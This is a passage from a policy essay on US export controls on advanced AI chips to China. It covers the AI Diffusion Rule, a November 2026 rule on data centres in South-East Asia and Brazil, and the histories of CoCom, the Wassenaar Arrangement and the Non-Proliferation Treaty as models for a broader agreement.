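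Two things could prevent such a bargain. If each government cares only about the gap between them, any gain for China is a loss for the United States, so there is nothing to share. China could also withdraw its concessions a year later and keep the models it had trained on imported chips. These obstacles are serious, but they depend on what the two governments want and how far they trust each other, both of which can change.

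### A danger or a lead?

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Raimondo expressed a similar aim when she later promised not to let China catch up.

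The Bureau of Industry and Security has given narrower reasons, which in 2022 were mainly military. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for its latest rule, again cites threats to national security and says the Bureau wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

The rule itself goes further and covers advanced models in general, whether or not they have a military use. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the Bureau as writing that the restrictions would hinder companies from "countries of concern" in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for super intelligence, the Bureau's term here for what most people call AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster likewise reads the whole series of controls since 2022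 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for both military and civilian AI.

A rule can apply to every state if it targets a danger, but not if it protects one state's lead. All states can obey a ban on supplying AI chips to laboratories that are developing biological weapons at the same time, and the ban would mean the same if China were the world's leading chip supplier. A rule that no state may come within two years of the leader in AI names no country, but it favours the leader and holds back all the others. If China took the lead in 2035, the rule would require the United States to stay two years behind, and no American government would sign a treaty on those terms.

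Defenders of the controls can reply that the American lead itself protects against danger. The same chips can train a translation program or help design a missile, and outsiders have trouble telling which is happening. A supplier worried about missiles may reasonably refuse to sell for either use, and a wide lead gives some protection against military uses that nobody detected. This is a good argument for the controls as national policy, and it probably explains why American officials have moved so easily between citing the lead and citing the danger. It does not turn the controls into a general rule, because China could make the same argument about American AI and the two countries cannot both be ahead.

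Recent policy fits Sullivan's formula less well. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would hardly have adopted the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way to sales of H200-class chips to China. The November 2026 rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos to users. Garekar explains in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that online shops and social media pose less of a threat to national security. So American policy does distinguish between some uses. It is still broadly right that the controls exist to keep China behind, but the lead Washington insists on appears to have shrunk since 2022.

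In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a commentary from the German China institute MERICS, Hmaidi and Chang observe that Western allies also want to limit China's military build-up, but that few accept an American claim to dominate AI. An agreement that covered only military dangers would probably attract more states than the present controls do, but it would also permit many of the sales that the controls now prevent.

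### Neutral criteria and the AI Diffusion Rule

The controls could set conditions that any country can meet instead of naming a target. The Dutch and Japanese rules already avoid naming China, but they let licensing officials decide which countries to restrict. A treaty would need to state its conditions openly.

The nearest American attempt at a universal rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau published on 15 January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying destinations that accepted certain safety and security conditions. The rule began by sorting countries into three groups, even though that aim sounds like an equal test for all of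 them.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 partners | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle | About 120 countries | Up to 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Barred | China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes | No sales |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip slightly older than the H200. A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. Hmaidi and Chang explain that the agreement required equivalent export controls and checks to stop American technology from reaching China.

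The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also sets out the rule's conditions for companies. A company in a middle-group country could buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Large cloud providers could exceed the national caps if they met strict security and reporting standards, but they could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 per cent in the group as a whole. American providers also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American provider with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have placed at most 70,000 in a middle-group country such as India.

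The security standards for companies were fairly neutral, since a well-run data centre could meet them unless its owners came from the barred group. The location limits favoured the United States and its close allies, reserving most of the computing power for them no matter how secure sites elsewhere were.

The country groups were even less neutral. Carnegie points out that the rule did not mention any way for a country to move from the middle group to the favoured one. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle group. India had the same basic cap as Austria, which has fewer than ten million people. The rule also split the European Union, with 10 members in the favoured group and 17 in the middle one. In Hmaidi and Chang's example, a cloud company with Austrian customers would have had a reason to build its data centre in Germany, where it needed no permit.

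The agreements on higher caps were the part of the rule most likely to attract members. A government that signed one would have agreed to control its exports in return for more chips. But it would have had no vote on the rule, and the Bureau could have changed the caps with another regulation. How many governments would have accepted is unknown, because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, when most of the duties were due to begin.

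Hmaidi and Chang had expected the new administration to keep the scheme because it suited an "America first" policy. But companies and foreign governments, including friendly ones, had protested. India and Israel objected to being left out of the favoured group. Exporters were unsure which parts still applied until the formal repeal eighteen months later.

Carnegie recommended keeping the system of country groups but repairing it. It wanted the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland among the favoured countries, more chips for India, and a clear statement that a country could earn a move to a more favoured group. Those changes would have addressed most complaints from American partners and might have made the system quite popular. They would have done nothing for China, because a country in the barred group still could not leave it by accepting inspections.

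If the same conditions applied to every country and concerned only conduct, such as accounting for every chip and admitting inspectors, China might meet them and would then be entitled to the chips. Adding a condition such as "is not under a US arms embargo" would keep China out, but Washington decides who is under such an embargo, so the condition would be an indirect way of singling out China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does give lasting privileges to states that tested a bomb before a certain date, which looks like a neutral criterion. But China had tested one by then, so it was among the favoured states.

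### The November 2026 rule and the states it covers

The United States can also extend its controls without asking for anyone's consent, and it did so on a large scale in November 2026.

Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent time on them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an official 2009 opinion, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014. Under that opinion, supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export, so a data centre in Malaysia could serve customers who were barred from receiving the chips. Garekar reports that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia.

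The Bureau released its rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Under one part, which applies worldwide, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Networked data centres that work as a unit count together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings.

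The other part applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had determined that they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Sales to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. Garekar calls this a two-tier operating environment.

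The exemption has a practical justification, since American companies answer to American courts and have a great deal to lose. But it depends on who owns a company, not on how secure the data centre is. The 2022 rules for factories in China also depended partly on ownership. In this respect the rule is less neutral than the AI Diffusion Rule, which let foreign operators qualify for larger purchases.

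The Bureau did not need any of the five governments to agree to the rule. It used a procedure that let it skip the usual public consultation beforehand. Foreign governments, like any company or trade association, can submit comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The rule gives data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Garekar adds that Washington will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may impose wider trade restrictions on them.

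*S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's position that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against businesses that use its territory to get around them and can help American officials carry out checks there. Singapore gave such help in June 2025, when the Bureau inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents on site.

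Wong was fairly relaxed about chip sales booked through Singapore. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but companies there used only about 1 per cent of the chips, and most of the rest never entered the country. He was more concerned about chips for local users. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for what Singapore calls trusted access.

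That arrangement could develop into one where countries accept inspections in return for chips, and a general regime might begin that way. So far, the duties fall mostly on one side. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests.

Malaysia had more to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said within two days that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By 1 December he was telling parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. "So we proposed (to the US): give us a list," he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names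 of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

The United States can require a licence for a shipment to Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, but it relies on Malaysian officials to find out where the chips go after they arrive.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States. He rejected any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His refusal does not directly conflict with the November rule, which mainly concerns chips entering Malaysian data centres, but it suggests that Malaysia would not join a treaty that required it to turn away Chinese industry.

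Brazil seems to have been surprised by the rule. Its government began by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, says the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy. He stresses that it is not an embargo, since Washington can approve or refuse each sale, though it decides by its own security criteria. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the Bureau for never explaining why Brazil was on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém. Without an explanation, Brazil can hardly know how to get off the list.

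China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

The rule added five countries to the restricted list without bringing in any members, meaning states that accept duties and get some say in the rules. Earlier changes followed the same pattern. In 2023 Washington extended the 2022 controls to countries in Central Asia and the Middle East, partly because it feared that chips were passing through them to China. In May 2025 Carnegie predicted that new controls on Malaysia and Thailand would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and force further rounds of controls. Brazil's appearance on the list eighteen months later fits that prediction, although the Bureau has published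 no evidence of smuggling there.

The method may still serve American purposes for some time. Data-centre operators in Singapore and Malaysia have strong reasons to comply, whatever their governments think of the rule, because they need Nvidia's chips. Hmaidi and Chang wrote of the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 that other countries would have to accept American terms until China or someone else could supply high-end AI chips.

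## What happened when earlier export-control groups widened their membership?

The United States and its allies ran a joint embargo against communist states from 1950 to 1994. In 1996 they set up a looser group, with Russia as a founding member. Comparing the two suggests what the chip coalition could lose by admitting states that do not share its aim. During the embargo, the members also quarrelled over whether to treat China more strictly than the Soviet Union, and the United States, which favoured stricter treatment, lost the argument.

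### A committee without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 and met in Paris. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, which members probably never put in writing. Members followed the licensing rules they had adopted unanimously, but they had no legal duty to do so, and CoCom could not punish those that broke the rules.

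West German officials told the Office that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France would not publicly acknowledge it and parliaments would have to debate the embargo. The governments behind the 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools kept it informal for similar reasons.

CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list. Its strictest part covered goods that no member would sell to a communist country unless all the others agreed to an exception, so one government could stop another's sale. Delegates considered requests for exceptions every week and seldom refused them. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. A government could override a refusal by invoking its national interest, but this happened only about a dozen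 times in three decades. More often, a government with a doubtful sale did not submit it to the committee.

CoCom grew from seven members in January 1950 to fifteen in 1953, and the larger group was no more lenient. By one estimate, the embargo list rose from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, and still had 265 in March 1954. The Korean War had begun in June 1950, and most of the new members relied on American money or protection.

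### The Battle Act

In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. Congress used that dependence as leverage in the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act. A country that let controlled goods go to the Soviet bloc risked losing all American military, economic and financial assistance.

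No country ever lost American aid for selling controlled goods. The president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security, and an exception granted in CoCom gave him grounds to make that claim. American diplomats therefore accepted some exceptions to avoid punishing an ally. The State Department published the details of such sales every year, which may have discouraged some governments. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat of losing aid had restrained trade. The MATCH Act would give US officials much less room to spare an ally.

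American leverage soon declined. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

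### Why the stricter list for China failed

In 1952, while Chinese troops were fighting in Korea, CoCom's members set up a China Committee, known as ChinCom. They agreed to withhold from China many goods they would sell to the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap between the two lists the "China differential". ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes CoCom as a tool for long-term competition with another superpower and ChinCom as closer to a punishment for China's part in the war.

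After the fighting in Korea ended in 1953, the gap between the controls on China and those on the Soviet bloc widened. In 1954 CoCom's members cut the list for the Soviet bloc by more than a third, to 170 items, without a matching cut for China. A British company could then sell some machines to Moscow that it could not sell to Beijing. The Soviet Union was China's ally and could pass such goods on, so the extra controls probably did more to reduce Western exporters' sales than to keep goods from China.

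According to a CIA paper of the time, most of the pressure for change came from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, largely for commercial reasons. Those four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected in principle to treating China differently from the Soviet bloc.

The controls were already weakening in practice. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, reported that requests for exceptions to ship embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in January 1957 that Britain had to consult its allies before relaxing the controls, but the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard (1957)).

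Britain had come close to acting alone a year earlier. In December 1955 Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, proposed taking goods off the China list without the others' consent. Dulles (1955) warned him on behalf of the US government, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that this would cause "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure". Macmillan agreed to wait for talks in Washington.

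By March 1957 American officials were ready to relax the China controls somewhat if the allies tightened those on the Soviet bloc, but the allies had little interest in the offer. Caccia (1957), in *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*, repeated his government's view that few would accept a single list made by moving items from the China list to the Soviet one. In May, The Press' *Trade with China* (1957) carried a correspondent's prediction that the United States would be "out on her own" unless it came into line.

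After three weeks of talks in the China Committee, Lloyd announced on 30 May that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. Goods that Britain already refused to sell to both stayed under embargo. It would lift controls on some of the others, limit the quantities of some and only monitor the rest. According to Hansard, the remaining members had been waiting to hear Britain's position, and Lloyd expected most of them to follow. They did, and the differential ended that year.

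The collapse Dulles had predicted did not happen. Macmillan, by then prime minister, remarked two weeks later that the split had caused little trouble in Congress or the press (Macmillan, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). President Eisenhower had helped by saying publicly that he saw little advantage in the differential. The United States kept its total embargo on China until 1971, and CoCom continued for another 37 years with a common list its members could tolerate.

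*Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes a second "China differential", a set of extra export controls on China, dating from 1969. It covered 42 items and was meant to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. Japan and the Western Europeans were already competing for Chinese customers, and American companies joined them from 1971. By March 1975, CoCom's members had removed every item from the differential except computers.

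Both differentials failed without any new member weakening them. The United States wanted stricter controls than its partners thought the danger justified, and the partners had other customers in mind. These failures may be a limited guide to today's controls, because China in 1957 was poor and could not yet build advanced weapons. Today's allies take the military danger from China more seriously, as Dutch policy on EUV machines shows.

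### Dropping the target

CoCom's members disbanded it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The 33 founders of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia, Ukraine and several other formerly communist states. Members failed to settle all their differences at the first full meeting in April 1996 and needed a second session in July, according to the Arrangement's own history.

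The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) departs from CoCom's practice on almost every point except unanimity.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 7 at first, 17 at the end | 33 at first, 42 now |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No state or group of states |
| Changes to the lists | Unanimous | By consensus |
| Sale of a listed item | For embargoed goods, all members had to agree | Each government decides for itself |
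| After one member refuses a sale | Other members normally had to refuse as well | Others may approve a similar sale, but must report it |

The reporting duty in the last row is the closest Wassenaar comes to disciplining its members. If Germany refuses to license a machine for a buyer and Italy approves an essentially identical sale within three years, Italy must tell all the members within 60 days, but Germany can only complain, not stop the sale.

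CoCom let each member veto changes to the list of controlled goods and veto other members' sales. A government that wanted strict controls could use the veto over sales, as the United States did 30 times in 1977. Wassenaar's founders kept only the veto over changes to the list. For a new technology not yet on the list, that veto is useful only to a government that wants no common control.

For many years this did little harm. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the 2000s and 2010s as a period of growth for Wassenaar and the three similar groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. India and Mexico, which had once suspected these groups of keeping advanced technology from them, each joined one or more of them. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the other three, but its applications stalled because existing members doubted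 its record on proliferation, and it lost interest.

### The Russian veto since 2022

Russia has used its veto to block new entries on the control lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The process was already slow. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years in favourable conditions, partly because members usually get only one chance a year to do so.

Despite the veto, members agreed at their December 2025 meeting to update the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and to remove some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls on chips, chipmaking tools or quantum computers. Removing an item requires every member's consent, as adding one does, so Russia cannot undo the older controls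 alone.

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carry on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one" (WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024)). But the arrangement's founding text has no procedure for expelling a member and requires consensus for every decision, so Russia could presumably veto its own removal.

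The like-minded members have instead adopted the blocked controls individually. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden drew up national lists that differed in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. An exporter could therefore need a licence in one EU country for a product that another did not control.

The EU then brought these lists together. The European Commission cannot create its own export controls, but it can update the EU list to match what member states have agreed internationally. In September 2025 it used commitments that EU governments had made as Wassenaar members to add items that Wassenaar itself had not listed (European Commission (2025)). The new entries included quantum computers, some advanced chips, and equipment for lithography, etching and depositing thin layers of material (University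 of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*). They took effect that November in all 27 EU states, including Cyprus, which is not in Wassenaar. Britain introduced similar controls a month later (Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025)).

A further EU update added equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks (the patterned plates used in EUV machines), wafer-cleaning tools, and more types of advanced computing chip, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published the update on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

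Russia has therefore delayed common controls on chip technology more than it has prevented them. But the workaround restores only part of the CoCom system. European governments again share a list of what needs a licence, though each still decides whether to grant one.

### A new CoCom or the old regimes?

Supporters of a new CoCom want the suppliers to agree on refusals as well. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a small group of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with chipmaking tools and later cover the rest of the chip supply chain. The group would supplement Wassenaar, whose lists set a minimum that members may exceed.

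The proposal combines incentives with threats. The STRIDE Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026, would require the State Department to seek common objectives with allies, including on the chemicals and gases that chip factories use. Trade agreements could reward countries that cooperate. Taiwan's agreement with the United States already requires it to add the foreign direct product rule to its own regulations in return for better access to the American market. The MATCH Act would pressure governments that refused to cooperate, much as the Battle Act was meant to.

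Just Security argues that matching export controls would protect allied sovereignty. If the Netherlands refused the same sales under Dutch law, the United States would not need to apply American law to ASML, and China would lose its grounds for punishing companies that obey foreign rules. The NXT:1980Di episode partly supports this, but China could still retaliate against the Dutch government, and the Dutch would still be following a policy made in Washington.

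CoCom also had trouble keeping its members in agreement. They accepted the embargo most readily when they needed American aid and faced a war. Once they disagreed about the danger from China, they would not keep a stricter rule for it. They also suspected the United States of protecting its own sales. In 1978, for example, Washington refused to let an American company sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, then reversed the decision the following year. A French company won the contract anyway. Washington's willingness to allow sales of H200-class chips to China could easily raise the same suspicion today.

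In a June 2026 SIPRI analysis, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta argue that governments should instead focus on the existing groups. In their view, rules that target no particular state and serve a common purpose, such as stopping the spread of weapons, have a legitimacy that controls against a rival lack. Many non-members model their own laws on the groups' control lists. When governments use export controls to win trade disputes, others do the same, and trust in the shared lists suffers. China's recent controls on critical minerals, which it has used against the United States and Japan, show how quickly the practice can spread.

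The paper also points out that proposals to replace the groups have gained little support, and that members discussed semiconductors and quantum computers in Wassenaar before adopting controls elsewhere. So even a blocked group has helped members prepare decisions. It is less useful if the United States stays away, and in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

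SIPRI's case is stronger for weapons proliferation than for the chip controls. A group that says it targets no country can help its members recognise dangerous technology, but it cannot commit them to keeping one country behind. Bromley and Maletta do not ask for that commitment. They suggest reconsidering China's membership applications, in the hope that China would align its controls more closely with the common lists, and they admit that this would be very difficult at present.

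### How much does breadth cost?

CoCom's membership doubled in its early years while its embargo list tripled, so a larger group does not necessarily forbid less. The number of members seems to matter less than whether a newcomer has both a reason to resist a control and the power to block it. Britain had both in 1957, though it was a founding member rather than a newcomer. Russia had the power from 1996, but it blocked little until its relations with the other members broke down.

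Russia's membership only partly explains why Wassenaar is so loose. In 1979, French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they wanted general guidelines instead of a committee that ruled on each sale. Wassenaar's founders adopted something close to the French proposal in 1996. With the Soviet Union gone, many allies would probably have insisted on making their own licensing decisions even if Russia had stayed out.

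Two cases are too few to separate these causes, because the main threat disappeared, the membership grew and the veto over sales ended within a few years of one another. Both groups also required unanimity, so neither shows whether a broad group could be strict if a large majority could add items to its list. States that feared being outvoted might never join such a group. Even Wassenaar, the wider of the two, includes fewer than a quarter of the world's states, so it is weak evidence about a universal regime.

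The cases give some idea of what would happen if China joined a chip group on Wassenaar's terms. China could veto any new entry on the control list, and would have good reason to veto controls on technology it was trying to buy. Wassenaar's reporting duties cover only exports to non-members, so the other members would no longer have to tell one another which chips and tools they sold to China or refused to sell. China would still have no right to buy the chips or tools.

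## How did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty get states to accept unequal duties?

The NPT has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), which makes it far larger than the Wassenaar Arrangement. China already has a privileged place in it as one of the five members that may keep nuclear weapons. Some of the other members agreed to forgo them because they wanted their neighbours bound by the same ban. Others wanted reactors and fuel, and several gave in to pressure from Washington or Moscow. Scholars still disagree about which of these motives mattered most.

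### What the treaty requires

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then, China as recently as October 1964. No other country can ever qualify, whatever it builds later. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its arsenal.

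The table gives the main duties from the full text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire them |
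| III(1) | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| III(2) | Must not supply non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards | Same |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to help others use it | Same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Same |
| VIII | Each can veto an amendment | Only those on the inspection agency's board can |
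| X | May leave on three months' notice | Same |

Article I requires fairly little of the five nuclear-weapon states. They may build more weapons and help one another do so, as the United States has long helped Britain. The United States also kept nuclear bombs in West Germany and other allied countries. It argued that this was legal because American forces controlled the weapons, and the Soviet Union did not contest this when the two governments drafted the treaty.

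Article III(2) is an export control that binds both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. Members may not sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. This applies even if the buyer is not a member.

Article IV calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable" but does not settle how far the right extends. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Iran has long insisted that the right includes enrichment plants. On that view, a member can get close to a weapon without breaking the treaty.

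Article VI requires members to negotiate on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and does not explicitly require them to disarm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice read it as also requiring them to conclude those negotiations, but did so in a non-binding advisory opinion. Article X lets a member leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It need only explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council.

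### How inspectors check

Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and declares all its peaceful nuclear material, which inspectors then check. For example, if a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180, it should hold 520. If inspectors measure only 517, they have to find out whether the difference is due to measurement error or theft. The IAEA assumes that a country might make a first bomb from about 8 kilograms, so even a small percentage error at a large plant could hide enough plutonium for a bomb.

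This kind of accounting cannot find material that a government never declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme. It employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from Western inspectors for nearly a decade, according to *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008). In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites in countries whose governments choose to sign one.

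The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. West Germany, Italy and Japan feared that this exemption would give American and British nuclear companies a commercial advantage. In December 1967 the United States and Britain therefore offered to open their civilian plants to the IAEA. The other three later made similar offers, though the IAEA inspects only a few of the plants on offer.

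### How governments negotiated it

The United States and the Soviet Union proposed rival drafts in 1965 and disagreed mainly about West Germany. Washington was considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, which several allies, including West Germany, would jointly own and crew. Moscow would not accept a treaty that allowed it. President Lyndon Johnson gave up the fleet to get the treaty, partly to quiet domestic opposition to the Vietnam War, according to *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the negotiations. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva.

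The August draft offered little to non-nuclear states. It mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, lasted forever, and created no duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. Over the next ten months, those states won changes on all three points. Mexico, which had just led talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, proposed articles on disarmament and on sharing technology. Italy and others objected to a permanent commitment, so the drafters limited the treaty to 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend it. Members also gained the right to hold a review conference every five years.

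*Into the bargain* gives three reasons why the non-nuclear states had so much influence. Earlier attempts at a treaty had failed, the superpowers needed wide agreement to make this one legitimate, and the talks in Latin America were going on at the same time. In this account, US-Soviet cooperation was necessary for a treaty but not sufficient.

The non-nuclear states failed to get a promise in the treaty that the five nuclear-weapon states would never use nuclear weapons against them, or that someone would defend them if another country did. The Vietnam War had made the United States wary of new commitments. Instead, the Security Council adopted Resolution 255 in June 1968, which welcomed the stated intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. Each of the three could veto Council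 action, so the resolution gave little assurance to a country that feared one of them. India, Pakistan, Brazil, Algeria and France abstained.

A week earlier, on 12 June, the UN General Assembly had endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. France, India, Brazil and Argentina abstained. The vote was not binding, and the treaty could not take effect until its three sponsors and 40 other states had ratified it. That happened in March 1970, but many other governments took decades to join.

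### China's change of mind

The government in Beijing did not vote on the treaty in 1968, because Taiwan held China's UN seat until 1971. It called the treaty a plot by the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly. Its view had hardly softened by September 1975, when Ji Dengkui, a Chinese vice-premier, spoke to a Romanian colleague about the treaty's first review conference. Non-nuclear states had complained there about the lack of progress on disarmament. Ji said the Americans regarded treaties as pieces of paper that anyone could tear up, according to Romanian archives described in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015).

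China moved towards the treaty in stages. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and agreed in 1988 to let inspectors into some civilian plants. In August 1991, two months after France announced that it would join the treaty, China said it would too. It acceded in March 1992, a few months before France.

By then, joining offered China a lot and required little of it. China wanted foreign reactors, and it wanted to repair its relations with the West after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Staying out after France joined would have left it the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The evidence for these motives is circumstantial, but the treaty's terms are clear. China kept its whole arsenal and accepted no compulsory inspections. Its main new duty was to stop helping other states get nuclear weapons, as it had reportedly helped Pakistan. Joining also made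 its old complaint about a superpower monopoly much weaker, because it had now accepted a share in that monopoly.

The negotiators of the 1960s chose a cutoff date that put China among the privileged states, even though it was still denouncing them. China could therefore join 24 years later without an amendment to the treaty.

### Restraint among neighbours

The other members had to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. A country may prefer to live without them if its rival does the same, yet fear being the only one without them. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly and did not want to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. A treaty that bound both countries would mean his government did not have to make that decision.

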